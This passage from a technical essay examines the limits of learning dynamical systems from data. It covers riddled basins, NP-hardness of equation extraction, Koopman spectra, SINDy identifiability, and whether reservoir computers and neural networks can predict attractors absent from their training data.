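Random noise therefore stops the system from working as a computer with unlimited memory. If each step shifts the point at random by about a millionth, the noise scrambles every binary digit after roughly the twentieth, leaving about twenty reliable tape cells in each direction. One can then divide the square into small boxes, estimate the chance of moving from each box to every other, and solve a finite set of linear equations for the long-run share of time in each box. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved in 2012 that a small amount of noise makes long-run statistics computable in this way for a broad class of systems, although noise also makes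 individual trajectories harder to predict.

### Riddled basins

Finite precision can also make prediction fail in a system that performs no computation. In *The End of Classical Determinism*, Sommerer measures this by choosing random pairs of starting states a distance ε apart and recording the share of pairs whose two states end on different attractors. For small ε, this share is proportional to ε^α, where α is the uncertainty exponent. For a particle with friction in a double well like the Duffing system's, α is 1, so ten times the precision gives a tenth as many uncertain outcomes.

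A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of each of its points contains a positive share of starting states that belong to another basin. One example occurs in a map whose state is a pair (x, y), with both numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, y doubles if the first binary digit of x is 1 and shrinks to a quarter of its value if that digit is 0, and then x loses that digit. If y reaches 1, the state moves to a second attractor.

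On average y shrinks, so many trajectories settle on the line y = 0. But a long enough run of ones in x will raise y to 1. Such a run can follow any number of fixed digits of x, so states that escape lie arbitrarily close to every state that settles. If q is the chance of ever escaping from y = 1/2, the chance from y = 2⁻ᵏ is qᵏ. Considering the first step gives q = ½ + ½q³, whose relevant solution is q ≈ 0.618. Even from y = 1/1024, about 0.8% of starting states escape.

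Suppose a forecaster knows the map exactly, knows that y is 1/2, and knows the first n digits of x. The forecaster predicts that any state that hasn't escaped after n steps will settle.

| Known digits of x | Precision | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One thousandth | 2.0% |
| 20 | One millionth | 0.7% |
| 40 | One trillionth | 0.09% |

Going from 10 to 20 binary digits makes the measurement a thousand times more precise but cuts the errors only by a factor of three. If the boundary were simple, the errors would also fall by a factor of a thousand.

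As in Moore's system, a finite number of digits can prove that a state will escape but never that it will settle. *Undecidability in Rn* (Parker, 2003) makes this precise with a notion of decidability that ignores sets of zero volume. Sufficiently riddled sets of positive volume are never decidable in this sense, but many of them satisfy a weaker criterion that allows an algorithm to be wrong on an arbitrarily small share of states. In the example, an algorithm with access to as many digits as it needs can predict "settles" once y falls below 2⁻²⁰ and be wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

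The riddling depends on the line y = 0 staying exactly in place. If the map also added one millionth to y at each step, any run of twenty ones would push the state out, and almost every x contains such a run. The attractor at y = 0 would disappear, though trajectories could stay near that line for a very long time. Symmetry can keep such a line in place, as in two identical coupled oscillators that move in step. According to Sommerer, this kind of unpredictability has practical consequences in systems such as electronic oscillators and chemical reactors.

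### Finding the equations can be NP-hard

A learner usually has to find the equations first. In *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010) study systems with a finite number of states that change at random. The probabilities p of the states obey dp/dt = Lp, where L is a constant matrix of transition rates. Rates between different states can't be negative, and each column of L sums to zero. The learner receives a snapshot E = e^(Lt), which contains the probability of moving from any state to any other in time t, and has to find a valid L.

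The difficulty is that a matrix can have many logarithms. A particle that hops clockwise round a ring of three sites at a rate of 3.63 hops per second (exactly 2π/√3) is back at its starting site after one second with probability 33.0%, and at each of the others with probability 33.5%. A particle hopping anticlockwise at the same rate has the same probabilities, so the direction can't be inferred from them. A spinning wheel can seem to turn backwards on film for a similar reason.

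In a larger system, each oscillating mode may have completed a different number of extra turns between snapshots, and the learner has to choose a whole number m for each mode. Only some combinations give valid rates. Cubitt and colleagues construct snapshots in which the validity conditions include

−1/2 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 7/6 and 1/2 ≤ mᵢ + mⱼ + mₖ ≤ 3/2.

Since the m's are whole numbers, each must be 0 or 1, and exactly one in each chosen group of three must be 1. Finding values that satisfy these constraints is a logic problem called 1-in-3-SAT. With 100 modes there are about 10³⁰ combinations to check.

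The puzzle is NP-complete, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Cubitt and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method for extracting L exists if and only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They prove the same for quantum systems. Unlike Moore's result, theirs doesn't rely on unrealistic precision, because the accuracy it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

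Whether P equals NP is still unknown. If they differ, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time methods, but it doesn't imply that the worst cases take exponential time.

Cubitt and colleagues say that the problem stays hard however much data one collects. This seems too strong, because their argument for several snapshots appears to need times that are whole multiples of one interval. In the three-site example, a snapshot after half a second would reveal the direction, since a particle moving clockwise is then at its clockwise neighbour with probability 37% and at the other neighbour with probability 30%. More generally, if no mode completes half a turn before the first snapshot, only one logarithm is possible, and standard software finds it quickly. The problem is therefore hard mainly when the snapshots are too far apart to capture the system's fastest motion. Cubitt and colleagues also observe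 that the dynamics people encounter are typically much easier to analyse than the worst case, but leave open why.

### When more data never settle the answer

Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, place no limit on computing time and let the learner measure the system everywhere. Their subject is the Koopman operator. Let F be the rule that takes each state to the next one, and let g be any quantity that depends on the state, such as position. The operator K turns g into the quantity's value one step later:

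(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

K is linear even when F isn't, so one can look for quantities that K multiplies, at least approximately, by a number λ. The set of all such λ is, roughly, the operator's spectrum. The quantity decays if |λ| < 1 and stays constant if λ = 1. Constant quantities matter for multistable systems because one that equals 0 in one basin and 1 in another would identify both basins.

Colbrook and colleagues consider all continuous, invertible, area-preserving maps F of a disk. The learner can measure F as precisely as it likes at points that eventually come arbitrarily close to every state. Even so, no sequence of algorithms converges to the correct spectrum for every such map, and no randomised procedure can guarantee convergence with a probability above 50%.

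The proof constructs a system on which a given learner fails. At any stage, the learner has used only finitely many measurements, so one can alter the map between the measured points without contradicting the data. A small alteration can change the spectrum drastically. (For comparison, rotating the disk by a third of a turn gives only three values of λ, while rotating it by an irrational fraction of a turn gives the whole unit circle.) After the learner responds, one alters the map again, and repeats this with ever smaller changes. The maps converge to a limiting system on which the learner's outputs never converge. Theorem 4.2 also relies on altering a law where there are no data, but its gap is a whole region without data, whereas the gaps in this proof shrink to zero.

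Further assumptions make the problem solvable, such as that F preserves volume and that there is a known bound on how far apart F can send two nearby states. Without enough assumptions, the learner must take several limits in succession. For example, it might have to collect unlimited data for a fixed list of quantities before lengthening the list, because no general rule determines how much data each list needs.

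| What the learner knows about F | Successive limits needed |
|---|---|
| It preserves volume, and the bound | 1 |
| Only that it preserves volume | 2 |
| Only the bound | 2 |
| Only that it is continuous | 3 |

Colbrook and colleagues tested their one-limit method on the Duffing system with and without friction. It converged in both cases, while the most widely used method kept producing spurious values of λ. They drew the starting states from a square that covers both valleys, so neither method was tested on an unseen basin. Their forecasts of Arctic sea ice more than one month ahead were more accurate than those of a deep network with 44 million weights, and their method took less than a second to train on a laptop. Useful forecasts are evidently possible despite the impossibility theorem, but the theorem means there is no guarantee that more data of the same kind will bring a learner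 without such assumptions closer to the right answer.

### What one trajectory can reveal

Most recordings cover far less than the whole state space. Shumaylov and colleagues proved that a single trajectory that leaves parts of that space unvisited can't identify a system among all continuous laws, so one trajectory is never enough to identify a multistable system in this class.

They present chaos as the main route to discovery, because chaotic trajectories explore so much of their surroundings. On the Lorenz-96 system, a standard test model of the atmosphere, predictions outside the training domain failed below the onset of chaos and began to succeed as chaos set in. But chaos isn't strictly necessary. Among analytic laws, a single trajectory that spirals into an equilibrium can be enough, because it crosses every line through the equilibrium infinitely often, ever closer to it. An analytic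 function that is zero at these crossings is zero along the whole line.

The same argument applies to the Duffing system. In principle, one trajectory settling into the right-hand valley determines the entire law, including the left-hand valley. But each turn of the spiral is only about a third as wide as the one before, so after ten turns the swings are about 80,000 times smaller than at the start, and any real measurement error soon hides them.

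A smaller class of laws makes discovery more robust. Shumaylov and colleagues consider classes with finitely many adjustable coefficients, for a chaotic system whose correlation with its starting state decays exponentially. If the attractor is rich enough to determine the law, the typical error of a least-squares fit is at most proportional to the measurement noise plus 1/√T, where T is the length of the recording. The bound applies to states on the attractor, and the error may be much larger at states far from it.

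Park and colleagues show that a model can also match the data well on the attractor while learning the wrong law. They trained a generative model, which learns to produce trajectories with the right distribution, on about a million samples of the Lorenz system. It did this well, but its exponent for contraction onto the attractor was −11.8 instead of −14.5. Training models to match derivatives worked well on the Lorenz system and also helped in a chaotic system with 127 variables, where these models estimated more than half of the first 64 Lyapunov exponents to within 10%, compared with two for ordinary training. However, this method requires the derivatives of the true system, which a recording doesn't supply directly.

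### Which limits affect ordinary systems

Undecidability is probably the least important of these limits in practice, since it requires more precision than noise allows in any real experiment. Moore calls the constructed systems "somewhat contrived", though he finds it plausible that three bodies moving under gravity are similarly complex. NP-hardness matters for large systems that an experimenter can observe only at long intervals. The Koopman result is a reason to state a bound on the system's smoothness before trusting a computed spectrum. Riddled basins are more relevant to physical systems, but mainly where a symmetry or some other constraint keeps an attractor's surroundings in place.

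None of these computational obstacles arise in the Duffing system or the two-variable neuron. Their basin boundaries are smooth curves, and once the equations are known, a laptop can find both attractors in well under a second. A flexible model trained on one Duffing basin still fails on the other because of the limit on what can be learned from data in a single basin.

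## When the form of the equations is known

SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, can succeed where flexible models fail. Göring and colleagues tested it on two systems with lists that contained the right terms. It recovered both basins of the Duffing system from data in one of them, using all polynomial terms up to the third degree. It also found the second chaotic attractor of their Lorenz-like system from a trajectory in the first attractor's basin.

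### Why one trajectory can be enough

SINDy treats each rate of change as a sum of library terms ψ₁, …, ψₘ with constant coefficients:

dx/dt = θ₁ψ₁(x, y) + … + θₘψₘ(x, y).

Each measured state gives one such equation, in which only the coefficients are unknown. For the second Duffing equation, the correct coefficients are 1 for x, −0.5 for y, −0.1 for x³ and 0 for the other seven terms. A learner can find them from the right-hand basin alone, and setting both rates of change to zero then gives all three equilibria, including the one at −√10.

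Göring and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if the library contains the right terms, one trajectory determines the system everywhere, unless some combination θ₁ψ₁ + … + θₘψₘ of the library terms, with coefficients that are not all zero, equals zero at every point of that trajectory.

If two laws from the library both fit the trajectory, their difference is also a combination of library terms, and it equals zero everywhere on the trajectory. If the only combination that equals zero there is the one whose coefficients are all zero, the two laws are identical.

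A Duffing trajectory that spirals into a valley meets the condition after two turns. By then it has crossed every line through the valley floor at four different points, and a cubic polynomial that is zero at all these crossings is zero everywhere.

### Identical data from different systems

The unit circle is a simple example of the exception. Consider the laws

dx/dt = −y − kx(x² + y² − 1)

dy/dt = x − ky(x² + y² − 1).

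On the circle x² + y² = 1 the added terms vanish, so the state moves around it at the same speed for every k. Elsewhere the distance r from the origin changes at the rate −kr(r² − 1). If k = 0, every trajectory is a circle around the origin. If k = 1, the unit circle is an attractor. If k = −1, it repels, so states inside it approach the origin and states outside it escape to infinity. An exact recording from the unit circle therefore fits three different topologies. SINDy would choose k = 0 because it gives the fewest terms, even if the true value is 1.

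Göring and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a system with two cycles, using polynomials up to the sixth degree. SINDy found the correct law from a trajectory that settled on the inner cycle, but a wrong one from the outer cycle, which is the unit circle. The inner cycle satisfies no polynomial equation of degree six or lower. On the outer cycle, the true equations reduce to dx/dt = 2y and dy/dt = −2x, so a plain rotation fits the data just as well.

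They also give a test that detects the exception in advance. The test sums the matrices vvᵀ over all data points, where v is the column vector of the values of all library terms at a point. The null space of the resulting matrix is the set of coefficient lists that it multiplies to zero, and these are exactly the lists whose combination of terms is zero at every data point. If the null space contains only the zero list and the library is right, the data determine the law.

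For the unit circle and a cubic library, the null space has three dimensions, spanned by x² + y² − 1 and its products with x and with y. Noise in real measurements makes eigenvalues of exactly zero unlikely, so an analyst would have to look for ones that are very small compared with the noise.

Göring and colleagues' remedy is to remove terms from the library until the null space is trivial. In this example, dropping x², x³ and x²y is enough. The only remaining solution is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x, which is wrong if the circle is an attractor, because the law that makes it one needs x³. A smaller library makes the answer unique, but leaving those terms out needs some other justification.

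More varied data are a safer remedy. If k = 1 and a trajectory starts at r = 1.1, its distance from the circle falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ within one turn, so nearly all the evidence about k comes from the start of the recording. If k = 0, each trajectory fails the test on its own, but two circles of different sizes pass it together, because a polynomial that is zero on both has degree at least four. How many trajectories are needed in general is a recent research question, and *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) found no earlier quantitative analysis of it.

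Göring and colleagues write that systems with an algebraic conserved quantity are not learnable, since every trajectory then satisfies an algebraic equation. This holds only if the library can express that equation. Without friction, the Duffing ball conserves its energy, y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40. A cubic library cannot express this fourth-degree polynomial, so one swing in the right-hand valley still determines the whole system. If fourth-degree terms are added to the library, one swing is no longer guaranteed to do so.

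Even linear systems can have this ambiguity. Suppose dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = λy, and the recording starts at y = 0. Then y stays at zero and the data contain no information about λ, so the origin may be a stable equilibrium (λ < 0) or a saddle (λ > 0). *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) cites the general rule that one trajectory identifies a linear system without outside inputs unless the trajectory stays in a subspace smaller than the full state space.

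*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) cites an earlier proof that almost all linear systems are identifiable from one complete, noise-free trajectory. According to the summary of the newer result in *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026), identification fails with positive probability for sparse systems, in which most coefficients are zero. For example, if nothing influences x and y, both stay constant, say at x = 2 and y = 3, so 3x − 2y = 0 throughout. SINDy is designed for sparse systems, so such failures may be more common in practice than the earlier proof suggests.

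### Missing terms and surplus terms

Theorem 4.1 offers no guarantee if the library lacks a term. When Göring and colleagues left out the cubic term, SINDy's Duffing model was at best locally correct. For small swings about the right-hand valley floor, the best quadratic substitute for x − x³/10 is about −2(x − 3.16) − 0.95(x − 3.16)². This puts the valley floor in the right place but the top of the hump at 1.05 instead of 0. The model has no left-hand valley, so a ball to the left of the hump accelerates away for ever.

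The software paper *PySINDy* (2020) advises users to choose terms from prior knowledge, and to start with polynomials if they have none, since these can recover the first Taylor terms of a smooth law. Those terms may be enough near the data but not for other regimes. For small swings, a pendulum's restoring force, −sin x, is nearly the same as its cubic and quintic Taylor approximations, but the three laws have different equilibria. The true force is zero at every multiple of π. The cubic, −x + x³/6, is zero only at 0 and ±2.45, and pushes the pendulum off to infinity beyond ±2.45. Adding the next term, −x⁵/120, leaves 0 as the only equilibrium.

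A missing term can also distort the others. In a falling-ball example from *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), the library couldn't represent the air resistance, and SINDy compensated by changing the constant acceleration. With a lower cutoff, the acceleration was nearly right, but the law gained an unphysical quadratic term.

Including every conceivable term doesn't solve the problem either. A very large library leaves the law underspecified and can also make the regression ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the data cause large errors in the coefficients (*Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism*, 2025). *Automatic Differentiation to Simultaneously Identify Nonlinear Dynamics and Extract Noise Probability Distributions* (2020) presents a version of SINDy for noisy data. On the Lorenz system with more than 20% noise, this version could handle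 polynomials only up to the fourth degree, about 32 terms.

Newer methods are designed to build the library automatically. *AutoSINDy* (2026) uses a genetic search to propose terms and removes redundant ones before the regression. On the Van der Pol oscillator, the search alone usually found the nonlinear term but missed a linear one in 116 of 160 runs. The combined method did better than either the search alone or ordinary SINDy, but it still selects terms by their fit to the training data, so it could easily miss a term that matters only in an unseen basin.

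### Almost the right terms

A good fit doesn't show that the terms are right. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, tested this on a pendulum that swings above three magnets and comes to rest over one of them. Its three basins are closely intermingled. They used next-generation reservoir computing, which has no random network despite its name. Like SINDy, it fits a weighted sum of chosen terms, but it predicts the next state instead of the rate of change, can use several past states as inputs, and doesn't try to set most weights to zero.

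With polynomial terms, most forecasts diverged to infinity. Even with 6,188 terms, the model captured only the areas close to the magnets.

| Nonlinear terms | Training trajectories | Starting states assigned to the right magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bell-shaped functions similar to the magnetic force | 100 | 53.4% |
| Exact magnetic forces | 100 | 98.6% |
| Exact magnetic forces | 1 | 85.0% |
| Magnetic forces, with magnet coordinates off by up to 0.01 | 100 | Below 50% |
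| None (random guessing) | – | 33.3% |

The single training trajectory came from one basin, yet the model mapped all three basins quite well, and smaller time steps raised its accuracy above 98%. The model with bell-shaped functions fitted the training data with a typical error of 0.0005 but often predicted the wrong magnet. Models of every type sometimes predicted the wrong magnet even for starting states from the training set, because small errors accumulated once the models ran on their own output.

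An error of 0.01, or 1% of the distance between the magnets, matters so much partly because the pendulum passes close above them. In Zhang and Cornelius's equations, shifting a magnet by 0.01 changes the force directly above it by about 1.25, compared with a maximum of 9.6. Because the basins are intermingled, small changes in the motion then lead to different outcomes. In the Duffing system, a 1% error in c moves the valley floors by only 0.5%. The bell-shaped functions did much better when Zhang and Cornelius raised the pendulum, which simplified the basins, but polynomials still failed.

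A second test used nine oscillators in a ring, where terms of the form sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) pull each oscillator toward its neighbours' phases. With these exact terms in the library, more than 99% of the predictions were right, and 97.5% were still right for a ring of 83 oscillators. With a library of sines and cosines of single phases, the predictions were about as accurate as guessing, probably because sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) expands into products of these functions and the library contained no products.

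Zhang and Cornelius call the result a "catch-22" because the learner must already know key facts about the system to learn it. The magnet experiment makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the magnet coordinates were fixed at the wrong values before training. Someone who knew the form of the force could fit the six coordinates too, although the fit would no longer be a linear regression.

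### Symmetry, conservation and physics-informed training

A learner may know a general principle, such as a symmetry, without knowing the terms of the equations. Mirror symmetry was enough to infer the dynamics in one Duffing basin from data in the other, but a symmetry doesn't always help. In the unit-circle example, every value of k gives a law that is unchanged by rotation about the origin, so knowing this symmetry wouldn't reveal k.

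Conservation laws can rule out some alternatives. If x² + y² is constant along every trajectory, k must be 0 and the circle cannot be an attractor. But this does not determine the speed on other circles. For example, the state might travel round a circle of radius r at an angular speed of r².

Shumaylov and colleagues prove that knowing a conservation law in advance can restore uniqueness if the learner also restricts the class of candidate laws. In their example, a single trajectory identifies this oscillator among laws whose matrix of partial derivatives changes sign when transposed. In two dimensions, however, the only such laws are steady rotations with a constant drift, which have only three parameters, so the uniqueness comes mostly from the restriction.

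When a frictionless ball rolls over a landscape of unknown shape, we can use energy conservation to find the height of the ground only at the positions the ball reaches. A ball that stays in the right-hand valley provides no data on the left-hand one.

Physics-informed training penalises a neural network for violating a known equation, including at states without data. Göring and colleagues object that this assumes knowledge of the domain to which the model should generalise. If the equation is complete, the penalty determines the dynamics in the left-hand Duffing valley and the data add little, but if only dx/dt = y is known, the penalty does not constrain the acceleration there.

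When an equation is only partly known, data can at least separate the known part from the unknown part. In an example from *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026), a quantity X₁ changes at the rate αX₁ + f(X₁, X₂), where f is an unknown function that is zero when X₂ = 0. Data with X₂ = 0 then determine α, and the remaining data determine f. The proof assumes that X₁ and X₂ can vary independently, so f stays unknown at unobserved combinations of the two.

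### Analytic laws and unstable extrapolation

Assuming only that the law is analytic would be far less restrictive than choosing a library. Exact data from one basin would then be enough to determine the law elsewhere. However, *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) proves that knowing the function in one region to within any fixed error, however small, gives no bound on its value elsewhere.

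Chebyshev polynomials show how fast polynomial errors can grow outside the interval where they are small. The polynomial Tₙ has degree n and stays between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1]. No polynomial of the same degree with this property grows faster outside that interval. Since T₁₀(2) = 262,087, a tenth-degree polynomial error of at most 0.001 on [−1, 1] can reach 262 at x = 2.

Such an error can move an attractor far. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has its upper attractor at x = 1. If a learner has data for x between −2 and 0, subtracting 0.001·Tₙ(x + 1) from the right-hand side changes it by at most 0.001 in that range.

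| Degree n | Error in dx/dt at x = 1 | Position of the upper attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 262 | 0.17 |

A cubic library therefore works well here because it contains the right terms and is small. A tenth-degree library also contains those terms, but it needs much more accurate data.

Extrapolation becomes more stable if the learner also knows a bound on the law's size for complex values of x. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) derives an accuracy guarantee for evenly spaced samples on [−1, 1] that no other method can substantially improve. For a function like 1/(1 + x²), an error of ε in the samples grows to roughly √ε at x = 1.1, so half the correct digits are lost. There is no guarantee beyond √2 ≈ 1.41, even though the function is smooth there, because it becomes infinite at the imaginary points ±i. Past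 a certain number, more samples help only if their errors are random and average out.

Trefethen finds that accuracy falls even faster in a long strip. If the function is bounded within a distance of 1 from the real axis, the number of correct digits falls by a factor of about 15,000 at 2π units beyond the data, so three correct digits there would require data accurate to 45,000 digits. Analyticity can thus help a learner extrapolate slightly beyond the training region, but an unseen basin is usually too far away.

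### How much the library assumes

One could object that anyone who knows the right function class already knows most of the answer. The tests with missing terms and misplaced magnets support this objection. So does the fact that, before any data arrive, the library excludes all the patched laws that made unseen basins unlearnable in Theorem 4.2.

Choosing a library does not fix the topology. The cubic library for two variables includes Duffing systems with one or two valleys, the Van der Pol oscillator with its single cycle, and all the laws in the unit-circle example. The data have to determine which of these is right, and a single trajectory is often enough. Assuming a cubic library is therefore a much weaker assumption than assuming that there is a second valley.

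The assumption is also partly testable. If the library can't fit even the training basin, Göring and colleagues take this as a strong hint that it lacks important terms. A learner can also fit several plausible libraries and compare their forecasts for the unseen region. If the forecasts disagree, that is a good reason not to trust any of them. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the libraries may all lack the same term.

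The objection therefore matters more in some fields than in others. Many standard models in chemistry, ecology and epidemiology are polynomial, and theory often explains why. For the brain or the climate, Göring and colleagues regard polynomials as at best a convenient simplification. In models like the two-variable neuron, the share of open ion channels is usually an S-shaped function of voltage, 1/(1 + e^((V₀ − V)/s)). The constants V₀ and s are inside the function, like the magnets' coordinates, so a linear regression can't find them. Without separate measurements of the channels, a physiologist would need a nonlinear fit, and recordings of a resting cell may cover too little of the curve for the fit to be accurate.

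## Predicting an unseen basin with flexible models

If nobody knows which terms belong in the equations, the obvious alternative is a flexible model that can approximate almost any law. Theorem 4.2 shows that such a model can't be guaranteed to predict an unseen basin correctly, but not how often it will fail in practice. Experiments have given conflicting results. In 2024, flexible models trained on one basin of the Duffing system missed the other, but in 2025 a reservoir computer trained on one basin of the same system found both.

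### The 2024 experiments

Göring and colleagues trained a piecewise-linear recurrent network, a neural differential equation and a reservoir computer on four Duffing trajectories from a single basin. They trained each type of model 50 times and tested it on a grid of 100 starting states covering both basins. The models reproduced the training trajectories well, but all three types missed the attractor in the other basin. Trajectories that started in the unseen basin typically ended at the attractor the models had learned.

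The group got the same result on its Lorenz-like system with two chaotic attractors, using much larger models (about 31,000 parameters for the recurrent network). Many of the neural differential equation's forecasts diverged. As with the Duffing system, training on both basins solved the problem.

The models could therefore represent the right answer, but training on one basin didn't produce it. Göring and colleagues examined the recurrent network to find out why and offered three explanations.

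Training starts from randomly initialised parameters, and a number called the gain sets their size. The group created many untrained networks, ran each from many starting states until it settled, and measured the spread of the final states. At a gain of 0.3, typical of current practice, every network had a single equilibrium. Larger gains produced richer dynamics, but those networks were almost impossible to train. In practice, training therefore starts from a network with one attractor, and fitting data from one basin does not require a second.

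The group retrained 20 networks that had learned both basins, 20 times each, on data from only one basin. The error on that basin hardly changed, but the error on the other rose about twentyfold. The same forgetting occurred in the Lorenz-like system and in a six-variable version of Lorenz-96 with two chaotic attractors.

To find out why the networks left a good solution, the group calculated the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in one direction. A positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upward in that direction, a negative one means it curves downward, and zero means it is flat to second order. The table gives averages over five networks that had learned both basins.

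| | Loss on both basins | Loss on one basin |
|---|---|---|
| Positive eigenvalues | 172 | 103 |
| Zero eigenvalues | 182 | 311 |
| Negative eigenvalues | 150 | 90 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 241 | 364 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | −0.0013 | −0.0019 |

Göring and colleagues conclude that solutions covering both basins are saddles, points with both positive and negative curvature, which the optimiser can escape more easily when the training data cover only one basin. The counts support a slightly different reading. Removing the second basin reduces the number of downward directions from 150 to 90, and the downward curvature is tiny in both cases. The main change is that flat directions grow from 36% to 62% of the total. Small random steps during training can move the parameters a long way along these directions and destroy the second attractor with little change in the loss. We would expect this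 if many parameters matter mainly for the unseen basin.

The saddles also depend on the networks having a small error on the training data. A network that reproduced the data exactly would have zero loss, the lowest possible value, so its loss could not decrease in any direction.

**Sharp minima.** Göring and colleagues also measured how far they could move the parameters in a random direction before the loss on one shared trajectory rose by 5%. This distance was smaller on average for networks trained on both basins than for those trained on one. Optimisers tend to end up in wide minima, so they may miss the narrower ones that cover both basins. I give this explanation the least weight of the three, because distance in parameter space is partly arbitrary.

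In these networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving the weights and thresholds of the other leaves the dynamics the same but changes the measured distance.

### A reservoir computer that finds the second valley

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, used the same Duffing equations and coefficients. They trained a reservoir computer with only 75 nodes on ten trajectories from the left-hand basin. Before each forecast, they warmed it up with the first ten observations of a new trajectory, about a tenth of a time unit.

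The reservoir predicted a second stable equilibrium in the right-hand valley, where the training data had none. Of 36 sample forecasts from both basins, 35 ended at the correct attractor. The method also worked when the reservoir received the ball's position but not its velocity. In that case, its errors on a grid of 22,500 starting states lay close to the basin boundary, where even a small forecasting error changes the outcome.

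Success depended heavily on where the training trajectories began. In the main experiment, Norton and colleagues drew starting positions and velocities between −10 and 10 and kept only the states in the left-hand basin. When they narrowed the range to ±8 or ±6, the reservoir still found the second attractor and much of its basin, but it sent many of the outermost starting states to the wrong attractor or to one that doesn't exist. At ±4, it missed the right-hand valley floor at 3.16 and produced a false attractor near 1.11 instead. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range didn't solve the problem. With a range of about ±7 or more, reservoirs trained on one basin were as accurate as those trained on both.

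The shape of the basins suggests why the range matters so much. Far from the origin, the two basins wind around each other, so trajectories from the left-hand basin also cross the right-hand side of the plane. For example, a ball moving left at speed 4 over the right-hand valley floor crosses the hump and comes to rest on the left. Wide-ranging training data therefore show how the ground pushes the ball at positions all around the unseen attractor, though only when the ball is moving fast. The reservoir has to extrapolate from high speeds to low ones, which is much easier than extrapolating to positions absent from the training data.

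With starting states limited to ±4, this information mostly disappears. Only about 2% of the eligible starting states lie beyond x = 3, so a set of ten trajectories will usually include none that start there. The unseen basin has no data in either case, but the gap is much narrower in the first.

### Three magnets

Norton and colleagues also tested the pendulum that swings above three magnets, whose basins are far more intertwined. Zhang and Cornelius had earlier found that standard reservoir computers failed on this system unless the warm-up lasted about as long as the pendulum took to settle, which left little to predict. With a shorter warm-up, the forecasts often ended in a physically impossible state with a non-zero final velocity, and a larger reservoir didn't help.

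The newer experiment used a reservoir of 2,500 nodes, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet. The reservoir received only positions, with a warm-up of 100 observations, or two of the 40 time units. It predicted the right magnet for 67% of the starting states, compared with 47% for always choosing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the end of the warm-up. Accuracy fell to 57% with a warm-up of 50 observations and 54% with 25.

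An accuracy of 67% is modest, but most of the errors seem to come from the intertwined basins rather than the missing data. In many of the settings Norton and colleagues tried, reservoirs trained on all three basins were about as accurate. False attractors occurred in only 9 of 90,000 forecasts.

The reservoir got the form of one attractor wrong. It predicted that the pendulum would circle forever in a small loop near one of the two unseen magnets instead of coming to rest. Norton and colleagues counted these forecasts as correct because the loop stayed within 0.25 of the true resting point, which is reasonable if the aim is only to predict which magnet the pendulum ends at. But the forecasts fail the strict standard of topological equivalence because they replace an equilibrium with a cycle.

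### Unseen attractors of a different kind

In both of these systems, the unseen attractors are copies of the training attractor, reflected in the Duffing system and rotated in the pendulum. Earlier work went further. Röhm, Gauthier and Fischer (2021), in *Model-free inference of unseen attractors*, studied a four-variable extension of the Lorenz system:

dx/dt = y − x

dy/dt = −xz + u

dz/dt = xy − a

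du/dt = −by.

With a = 2 and b = 0.8, the system has two mirror-image limit cycles and a torus, on which the motion combines two rhythms and never exactly repeats. Röhm and colleagues trained a reservoir of 300 nodes on one noisy trajectory around one of the cycles. Their best reservoirs reproduced the other cycle and the torus. Since no equivalence can map a cycle onto a torus, this is a topological shift even by the strict definition.

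The noise was essential because without it, the trajectory soon settles onto the cycle and then provides no information about the surrounding flow. Random forcing kept pushing the state slightly off the cycle in every direction, so the reservoir could learn how it returned. Adding noise to a clean recording afterwards didn't work, presumably because noise added this way contains no information about how the real system responds to a disturbance.

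This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, about 1,500 of 2,000 randomly generated reservoirs failed to predict the second cycle, even with tuned settings. Second, each forecast began with 1,000 true observations from the unseen basin, covering about twenty oscillations. By then the real system was already close to its attractor, so the reservoir only had to continue the motion, not predict where a new starting state would lead.

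A harder version of the task sets a = 6 and b = 0.1, where the system has two mirror-image chaotic attractors and a torus. Röhm and colleagues trained on one chaotic attractor and never fully recovered the other two attractors. The best reservoirs got the type and rough position of the unseen attractors right but misplaced them along u. Others replaced the torus with a limit cycle or missed an attractor. Some of these failures were impossible to detect from the training data, because the reservoir had reproduced the training attractor well and its other forecasts looked plausible. Röhm and colleagues suggest that anyone who knows two attractors of a system could train on one and test on the other.

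Gauthier, Fischer and Röhm (2022), in *Learning unseen coexisting attractors*, returned to the harder version with next-generation reservoir computing, which fits a weighted sum of chosen terms. They trained the model only on the torus, and it reproduced both chaotic attractors with a total error of 0.024, compared with 2.4 for the best standard reservoir. The model needed only one extra observation to start, so they could also test how well it predicted which attractor each starting state leads to. It was correct for about 90% of starting states in a region where the basins are finely interwoven, and for about 80% when they replaced the extra observation with an estimate.

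This success is closer to SINDy's than to Norton's because the model started with a largely correct structural prior. Gauthier and colleagues chose quadratic terms because the true equations contain no terms of higher degree. They expect extrapolation to fail when the law is discontinuous, and to become harder when terms that are negligible in the training region dominate elsewhere.

### Why the two Duffing results differ

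The reservoirs in the two Duffing experiments differed in many ways at once.

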